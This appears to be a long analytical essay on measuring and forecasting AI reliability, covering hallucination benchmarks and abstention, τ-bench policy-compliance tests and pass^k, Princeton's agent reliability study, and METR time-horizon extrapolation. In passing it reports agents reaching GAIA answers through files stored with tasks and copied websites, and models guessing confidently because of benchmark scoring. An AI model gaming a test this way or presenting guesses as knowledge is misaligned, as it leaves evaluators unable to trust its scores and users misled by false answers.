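A model first learns by predicting text, and if it can't tell true statements from false ones, it will sometimes write false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

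Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). AA-Omniscience sets k at 1, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That is far too low for prescribing. To make 99% the cut-off, a wrong answer would have to cost 99 points.

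Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that companies already compete on, and they think extra hallucination tests won't be enough. Artificial Analysis has partly done this in its general index of AI models, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

Other explanations for hallucination imply different remedies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, because people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. If this is a major cause, new benchmark scoring would help only if companies also changed how they collect ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. But the proof gives no reason to expect frequent errors in any particular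 job, and a system can refuse inputs it can't handle.

The AA-Omniscience results support part of the Kalai argument by showing that knowledge and the tendency to guess can vary separately. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. Artificial Analysis calls the second percentage for each model its hallucination rate, although it excludes every question the model got right.

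Hallucination rates for Google's models have since fallen sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was above 75% in November 2025, according to the comparison in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large fall. This shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused the guessing.

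### What abstaining costs

A system can lower its error rate immediately by abstaining, without learning anything new. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about medicines. It has a 98% chance of being right on each of 600 questions, 80% on each of 250 and 30% on each of the other 150, and it can identify which group each question belongs to.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Passed to a pharmacist | Error rate over all questions |
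|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 833 | 167 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Skip the 150 hardest | 788 | 62 | 150 | 6.2% |
| Answer only the 600 easiest | 588 | 12 | 400 | 1.2% |

Skipping the 150 hardest questions is worthwhile in most jobs, because it gives up 45 right answers to avoid 105 wrong ones. Skipping the next 250 gives up 200 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it often would in prescribing medication.

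The last 12 errors are harder to remove because the model was confident about those answers. Reaching three nines would take either more knowledge or a better way to identify doubtful answers. Abstention also depends on calibration, meaning that answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. If the model were right on only 90% of the 600 easiest questions, the strictest policy would leave 60 errors instead of 12.

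The leading models of late 2026 have made this trade differently. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the revised AA-Omniscience questions right and has a net score of 46, so it gets 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share it gets right, then

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which gives c ≈ 59% and about 5% wrong. In the remaining 37% or so, Carbon mostly abstained or gave a partial answer.

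For every 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For a firm that could be sued over a wrong answer, Carbon would be much better, provided someone is available to answer the questions it skips.

### How fast the errors are falling

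The failure-halving time is how long the error rate on a fixed set of tasks takes to fall by half. If the rate falls from a to b in m months, the halving time is m ÷ log₂(a ÷ b). Few tests stay the same for long enough to calculate this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that tests meant to challenge AI for years now last only months before models master them.

Scores on the original AA-Omniscience questions are available for models released about 12 months apart. Claude 4.1 Opus, from August 2025, got 36% right and 31.2% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, which was out by early September 2026, got 67% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 43, so it got 24% wrong.

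12 ÷ log₂(31.2 ÷ 24) ≈ 32 months

Because the published scores are rounded, the true halving time could be from about 26 to 41 months. If every question without a fully right answer counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 64% to 33%, and the halving time is much shorter.

12 ÷ log₂(64 ÷ 33) ≈ 13 months

Fable gained mostly by answering questions that Opus had declined or got wrong, but it still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. The 13-month figure measures how fast knowledge grew in one company's models, and the 32-month figure measures how fast their false answers became rarer. The 32-month figure is closer to what an insurer would want to know, but it is less stable, because the company could cut it sharply by training its next model to abstain.

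Results from the revised test should not be added to this series. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. The new version also uses a different AI grader from the one in the original paper. Most models score lower on the new version, while Fable 5.1 scores 46 on it and scored 43 on the old one, but these differences don't measure any change in the models themselves.

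Scores from Vectara's two leaderboards can't be combined into a single trend. The old one used about 1,000 articles, and the best models had hallucination rates below 1%, too close together to rank. The new one has more than 7,700 articles, some of them far longer, and the lowest rate at its launch was 3.3%. Combining them would make models appear to have become worse at summarising. Even the old leaderboard's scores aren't all comparable, because Vectara replaced the first version of its detection software partway through.

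### What the scores leave out

AA-Omniscience deducts the same one point for a wrong publication date as for a wrong maximum dose. Harvey's test separates material hallucinations from trivial ones, but it doesn't record whether a mistake would lose the client $500 or the whole case. None of these scores includes the loss per error, which the break-even rule requires.

Benchmark questions also differ from those in a real job, because testers choose hard ones to separate the models. Suppose 95% of the questions at a clinic are routine and an AI gets 0.2% of them wrong, while the other 5% are as hard as a benchmark's and it gets 22% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is about 1.3%, far below its benchmark figure. If the hard share doubles to 10%, the error rate rises to about 2.4%, even though the AI hasn't changed. A clinic would need to know its own mix of questions before it could use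 the benchmark.

Real work also involves more than answering separate short questions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) notes that benchmarks test short and long answers separately, so they can't show whether a model gives the same fact in both. It tests this by asking a model five questions one at a time and then all together. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

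Errors in the answer key become a problem as models approach 100% accuracy. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, which is roughly what the SimpleQA paper estimates for its own test. A model with a true error rate of 1% would then have a measured error rate of about 4.0%, because it would be marked wrong for correct answers that disagree with the key. If its true error rate fell to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 3.1%. The model would be making a tenth as many errors, but a forecaster using the measured rates would calculate a failure-halving time about nine times too long. Testers can correct the faulty questions, as Artificial Analysis did, but that creates a different test, so the series of results has to start again.

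## Benchmarks of policy compliance and repeated runs

An AI that renews prescriptions or pays refunds must state facts correctly, ask the customer the right questions, follow the firm's written rules and change the right record. It must do this for every customer with the same problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of these skills and a way to score repeated runs. The paper came from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service.

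### One task from start to finish

In one airline task, a customer asks to change a flight in basic economy, the cheapest fare. A second language model plays the customer, following a short script that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for searching flights and for looking up, changing or cancelling bookings. It looks up the booking to find the fare class and checks the policy, which forbids changes to basic economy flights. The agent should refuse the change and suggest cancelling the booking and making a new one. If the customer agrees, the agent does both.

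A program then compares the airline's database with the state it should be in. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a later version of the test, in which the agent must also have told the customer everything the task required. There is no partial credit, so an agent that cancels the old booking correctly but books the wrong date fails.

This check costs little and needs no human judge, but it misses some errors. When the policy requires the agent only to refuse, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that gets confused and does nothing also passes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies these as the tasks where scoring the outcome and the agent's behaviour gives different results. False statements also leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass after promising a refund that the airline doesn't offer. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for this mistake.

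### What pass^k measures

The score for repeated runs, pass^k, is the probability that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the runs are independent and p is the chance of success on a given task, then

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs can have a pass^8 anywhere from about 43% to 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. It scores about 43% (0.9⁸) if it has a 90% chance of success on every task, and 90% if it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other one. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest has a pass^8 of about 80%.

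Testers estimate pass^k for a task by counting the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, those runs form ten possible pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

The agent with a pass^8 of 43% and the one with 90% both fail one customer in ten. The agent with 90% is easier to manage because it fails on the same requests each time, just as System A, the imaginary renewal software, was always wrong about the same patients. Once testing has found those requests, the airline can send them to its staff. The agent with 43% could take a majority vote over several runs, as System B could, only if it first made those runs on a copy of the database, because it can't cancel a real booking three times and keep the most common result.

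Real agents fall between the two patterns. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its runs on Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had either always passed or always failed each task.

*Divergent Paths* ran three newer models 50 times each on 200 tasks. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. These counts include tasks that a model failed only once in 50 runs. The researchers had also screened the tasks beforehand, so the proportions may differ on the full test. Many of these failures would not show up in a test with fewer runs. A model that fails a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing it five times in a row.

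### Scores and faulty tasks

In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded on 35% of the airline tasks. Better models and corrections to the test have both raised scores since then. *SABER* (2025) audited the 50 original airline tasks and found errors in 24. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from canceling.

The faulty tasks lowered scores a good deal. Princeton University's *Benchmark* pages list a best accuracy of 58.8% on all 50 tasks in the original set and 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks in the corrected set. Testers' mistakes can also raise scores. Princeton withdrew one group of results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions had included examples from the test, according to the university's *TAU-bench Airline*.

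Sierra released a successor, τ²-bench, in June 2025, with telecom tasks in which the agent has to guide the customer through steps the customer must take. A third version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 29 of the 50 airline tasks as changed, including all seven in which it had separately found that the policy did not settle the right answer. Two of the seven depend on the same clause, yet the new version changes the customers' scripts so that a workaround is permitted in one and forbidden in the other, and leaves the clause as unclear as before. Firms face the same difficulty with their own rules, because they can't count an agent's errors until someone decides what an ambiguous rule means.

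Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* also added harder banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then carry out several actions in the right order. GPT-5.2, the best model at the release, succeeded on about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so finding the rules was not the main difficulty.

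| Test | When | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | June 2024 | 61% |
| τ-bench airline, all 50 tasks | June 2024 | 35% |
| The same tasks, Princeton's runs | Models released up to January 2026 | 58.8% |
| The 26 sound airline tasks, Princeton's runs | Models released up to January 2026 | 83.1% |
| τ³-bench banking | March 2026 | About 25% |
| τ²-bench airline, OpenRouter's runs | November 2026 | 80.0% |

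The last row comes from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that passes users' requests to AI models. GPT-5.1, then about a year old, led it on November 20, 2026. In what appears to be a copy of an earlier version, the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 78% and 80%. These models differ widely on other tests, so the airline tasks probably can no longer show which is better at customer service, perhaps because some of the answer keys are still in dispute. The flat scores therefore probably don't mean that progress has stopped.

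### What simulated customers leave out

The simulated customer causes some failures on these tests. If it asks for the wrong thing, no agent can complete the task. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) corrected scripts that had confused the model playing the customer, and had that model reread its instructions before each reply. The rereading alone raised one agent's success rate by 1.8%.

But simulated customers also make the job easier. Their scripts normally contain the facts the agent needs, whereas a real patient may not know that a hospital doctor stopped a drug, or may lie to get a prescription. The conversation also ends when the task does, so no customer can call back the next day about a wrong charge. The test therefore can't measure how many errors customers would catch before those errors did much harm.

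Newer tests add some of the missing variety. τ-trait gives the customers different personalities and includes 20 telehealth tasks among its 218, according to *CAST* (2026). *τ-Voice* replaces typed messages with phone calls that have background noise, interruptions and a range of accents. In Sierra's March results, text agents that reasoned before replying succeeded on about 85% of tasks, while voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% under these conditions. In a common failure, the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address and then could not confirm who was calling. These figures predate the current models, but they show how far a score from typed conversations can overstate performance on the phone.

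### Errors over many steps

Most high-liability work takes many steps. If each step had a 99% chance of success and any error ruined the task, an agent would complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. Agents can notice and fix some of their errors, though, so real success rates may differ from these figures. Models based on hazard rates, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, are meant to describe how success rates actually fall as tasks get longer.

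The kind of step matters as well as the number. *SABER* compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench and separated steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that only look something up. Each additional wrong step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's success rate from 80% (odds of 4:1) to 24% (about 1:3). Wrong lookups had little or no effect, presumably because the agent could look again.

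This suggests putting checks just before the steps that change a record, as *SABER* proposes. Such a check would help less with a renewal that goes wrong because the agent never opened the hospital's note, since the final step would look correct given everything the agent had read. *SABER* also found that errors become more common as conversations get longer, because agents drift from their role and act on constraints that no longer apply.

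GAIA, a test of general assistants, has three levels of difficulty, from simple lookups to problems that need many tools. In a 2026 study, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence predicted their success slightly less well at the higher levels. Consistency improved with difficulty for some models and worsened for others.

### The Princeton study

That study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics. Its first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months.

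| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; a combined score for both |
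| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; how mild the harm is when the agent breaks one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where they could control it. They also wrote five paraphrases of each request, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

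Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months, while overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when a request was reworded. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends pass^k into one measure that covers both rephrased requests and failing tools. The newest models in the Princeton study broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

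Predictability was the weakest dimension. The models' stated confidence had moved closer to their actual success rates, but on one of the two tests, most models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An agent with this problem can't pick out its doubtful cases for a person to review.

Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in the first version, but the formula had a mistake. It gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the figures were in effect the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. The corrected score for a task is

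(2 × success rate − 1)²

which gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five. With the new formula, scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. That increase comes largely from the correction, so forecasters shouldn't read it as progress.

The old figures still allow an estimate of pass^5. The most accurate agent on the 26 airline tasks succeeded in 83.1% of its 130 runs, and its five runs had the same outcome on 20 of the tasks. It must therefore have succeeded all five times on 17 to 20 tasks, which puts pass^5 between 65% and 77%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^5 would have been 40%. All its failures were on six to nine tasks, so this agent was closer to the manageable pattern than the study's warnings about inconsistency might suggest.

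The dashboard now covers 15 agents and 24 months of releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the models that lead in late 2026. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a reliability score of 0.89, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability score of 0.81, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5's confidence was also a better guide to whether it had succeeded. Given one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% by chance. On GAIA, though, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

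The GAIA results warrant some caution because the Princeton team found that agents could reach the answers in a file stored with each task and on websites that had copied the test. The team has since closed these routes.

### Which trend line fits

In the essay that accompanied the study, Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes work without supervision calls for three to five nines of reliability, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Their range is close to the earlier thresholds for dropping a human reviewer, which are 2.9 nines when an error costs $10,000 and 4.9 when it costs $1 million.

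They also give three ways they could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running the experiments, so they probably didn't pick metrics to suit their conclusion. But two-ninths of the overall score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which might matter to an auditor but would not matter to a customer who gets the right refund.

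Rabanser and colleagues reject the idea that accuracy will rise until reliability hardly matters in high-stakes work. Even if an agent is right 99% of the time and its errors are random, its 1% error rate is ten to a thousand times what they would accept for such work.

Finally, reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. The researchers calculate that a straight line through the scores reaches 100% in three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

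We can't tell from the scores whether reliability is rising in a straight line or its shortfall from 1 is shrinking by a constant fraction. Suppose reliability is 0.85 today and was 0.775 eighteen months ago. On a straight line, it reaches 1 in three years. If the shortfall keeps shrinking by a third every 18 months, as it did from 0.225 to 0.15, reliability takes more than 18 years to reach 0.999. Halfway through the observed period, the two curves differ by only 0.004, while a single task on a 26-task test is worth almost ten times that.

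There are still reasons to prefer the curve. A straight line would have to stop abruptly at 100%, and Littlewood and Strigini's record of software failures shows faults becoming harder to find as testing goes on. The curve also makes the gap between gains in accuracy and reliability look smaller. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points and reliability by eight, but the failure rate fell by 48% and reliability's shortfall from 100% fell by 42%. This comparison may overstate GPT-5.5's improvement, since Princeton ran GPT-5.2 at several reasoning settings and the entry used here may be the one without extra reasoning. The shape of the curve is therefore easier to defend than any particular rate of improvement.

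Neither line shows when agents will succeed 99.9% of the time, because the reliability score is not an error rate. An agent that failed every task in the same way, and predicted that it would fail, could score well on consistency and predictability. Forecasters need the failure rate on a much larger set of sound tasks. The τ²-bench suite has 278 tasks, so a perfect score would show only that an agent's error rate was below about 1.1%.

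## Extrapolating success rates to high reliability

Most benchmarks are too small to show a 99.9% success rate, so forecasters measure success on harder work, where failures are common, and extend the trend to easier work, where failures are rare. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability, such as 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and agents often finish much sooner.

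### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up software that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

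Each AI agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR scores every run as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

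An agent can consistently succeed on some tasks near its time horizon and consistently fail on others of similar length, so the horizon doesn't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

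### The trend and the latest figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter and doubled every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster growth. With the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so some of this acceleration came from the change of tasks.

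Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the growth rate. The revision gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 4.3 months each would shift a forecast by only about five months.

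By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tests, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

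METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal cites The Information's account of them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

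The same update tested models on judgement, where they did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steep trend therefore describes work that a program can check. A legal brief needs a lawyer to check it, and a wrong prescription renewal may go unnoticed for weeks.

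### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) acknowledges that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which matches the 3/n rule. The January set had 228 tasks across all lengths.

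The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and nearly all of them would have to work properly. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. This is fairly weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and METR acknowledges that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate.

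A separate METR analysis shows that the choice of curve can distort both the 50% and 80% horizons. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and the standard curve fits these failures poorly. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours.

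Failures on easy tasks matter even more when the target is a 99% success rate. One of METR's alternative curves gives agents at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however short. If that curve is right, agents can't reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks. A forecaster would then need to know how fast the 0.5% minimum is shrinking, which the growth of the 50% horizon doesn't show.

### The constant-hazard model

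Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizons that METR can't measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. In other words, the hazard rate is constant. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length t,

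chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Solving for the length at which the chance of success is p gives

p horizon = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 80% success, the formula gives 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%), which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. The formula gives about 1/70 of the 50% horizon for 99% success and about 1/700 for 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

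If an agent's time horizon doubles every seven months, these ratios can be converted into waiting times. To do with 99% success what it now does with 50%, an agent needs a horizon about 70 times longer, which takes 6.1 doublings, or 3.6 years. Ord rounds this to four years. Each further nine of reliability requires a tenfold longer horizon, which takes log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings, or about 23 months, hence Ord's estimate of two years per nine.

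With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the first step takes 26 months and each further nine of reliability takes about 14 months. With the 3.6-month doubling time in the latest reports, each further nine takes one year.

In the model, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length when failures are rare, so the failure-halving time equals the horizon's doubling time.

### What a different curve changes

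Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve did. The two are close together between 20% and 80% success, where most of the data lie, but they separate at high reliability. On METR's curve,

p horizon = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1 ÷ β)

The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon at a slope of 1, and about 1/310 at a slope of 0.8. Both slopes are realistic, because 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons imply slopes between about 0.77 and 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a slope of only about 0.6.

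A lower slope (β) also makes each nine take longer, because each nine requires 3.32 ÷ β doublings of the horizon. The table applies the different curves to an agent whose 50% horizon is 40 hours, or one work week, and doubles every 4.3 months.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Time per further nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 14 months |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14 months |
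| METR's curve, slope 0.8 | 8 minutes | 26 seconds | 18 months |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 68 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 24 months |

Suppose a firm wants 99.9% success on software tasks that take a person ten minutes. With a constant hazard, the agent's 50% horizon has to grow from 40 hours to about 115, which takes seven months. At a slope of 0.8, it has to reach about 940 hours, which takes 20 months. At 0.6, it has to reach about 16,600 hours, which takes just over three years. All three forecasts assume the same starting horizon and growth rate.

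The slope of 0.6 may be partly noise. METR predicted results on unseen tasks better when it gave all models the same slope than when it estimated one for each. But there is also evidence that no single slope fits all task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and let the slope vary with task length. Between about two and 30 minutes, a task's length made little difference to how hard it was for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

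Several of the 99% horizons in the table fall inside this flat stretch, which is a problem for extrapolating to 99%. METR's curve implies that an agent will be much more reliable on three-minute tasks than on 30-minute ones, but Fithian's result suggests that the difference is small.

### Is the hazard constant?

Ord has since abandoned the constant-hazard model. After an analysis by Hamilton, he concluded this year that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their hazard declines as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra number for the hazard's shape. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

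For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes the 99% horizon shorter, because more of the risk comes near the start of a task, where even short tasks are exposed to it. With a shape parameter of 0.9, the 99% horizon is about 1/110 of the 50% horizon, and with 0.6 it is about 1/1,160.

Zhao accepts that the overall curve flattens in this way but shows that one can't infer from it what happens within a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant hazard would predict 8% success at eight hours. The agent instead succeeds 36% of the time, because it still completes most of the easy tasks. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

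Zhao proves that any averaged METR curve with a slope below 1 could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. Zhao cites a study of METR's data that estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs (pass^4). That length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so the result suggests that the hazard rises during a task, whereas Ord's new view is that it falls.

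But that inference assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 24 or 48 sums that began with the same 24. The model got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model showed the same effect. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

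The reason an AI fails affects what a firm should do more than it affects when the firm can expect a 99% success rate. If most failures come from a few hard kinds of task, the firm can give those tasks to people. If long prompts make every step harder, it can split the work into shorter jobs.

### From software to other work

METR's trend is mostly based on software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen. If such work improves at the same pace, it lags software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 4.3 months per doubling.

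The gap can be just as wide within AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, so they are less direct than METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October, Naam finds, than the METR trend would predict. If so, adding a fixed delay to METR's dates would still give forecasts that are too early.

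Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents improved more slowly on messier tasks, such as those where conditions change during the work. Agents did worse on these tasks but improved at a similar rate. But a program could still score these tasks. METR later found that agents' success rates dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### A slower trend from workers' ratings

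In July 2026, the research group MIT FutureTech published a study that covers a much wider range of jobs. Workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. AI's failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, AI will succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. Legal tasks had the lowest success rates.

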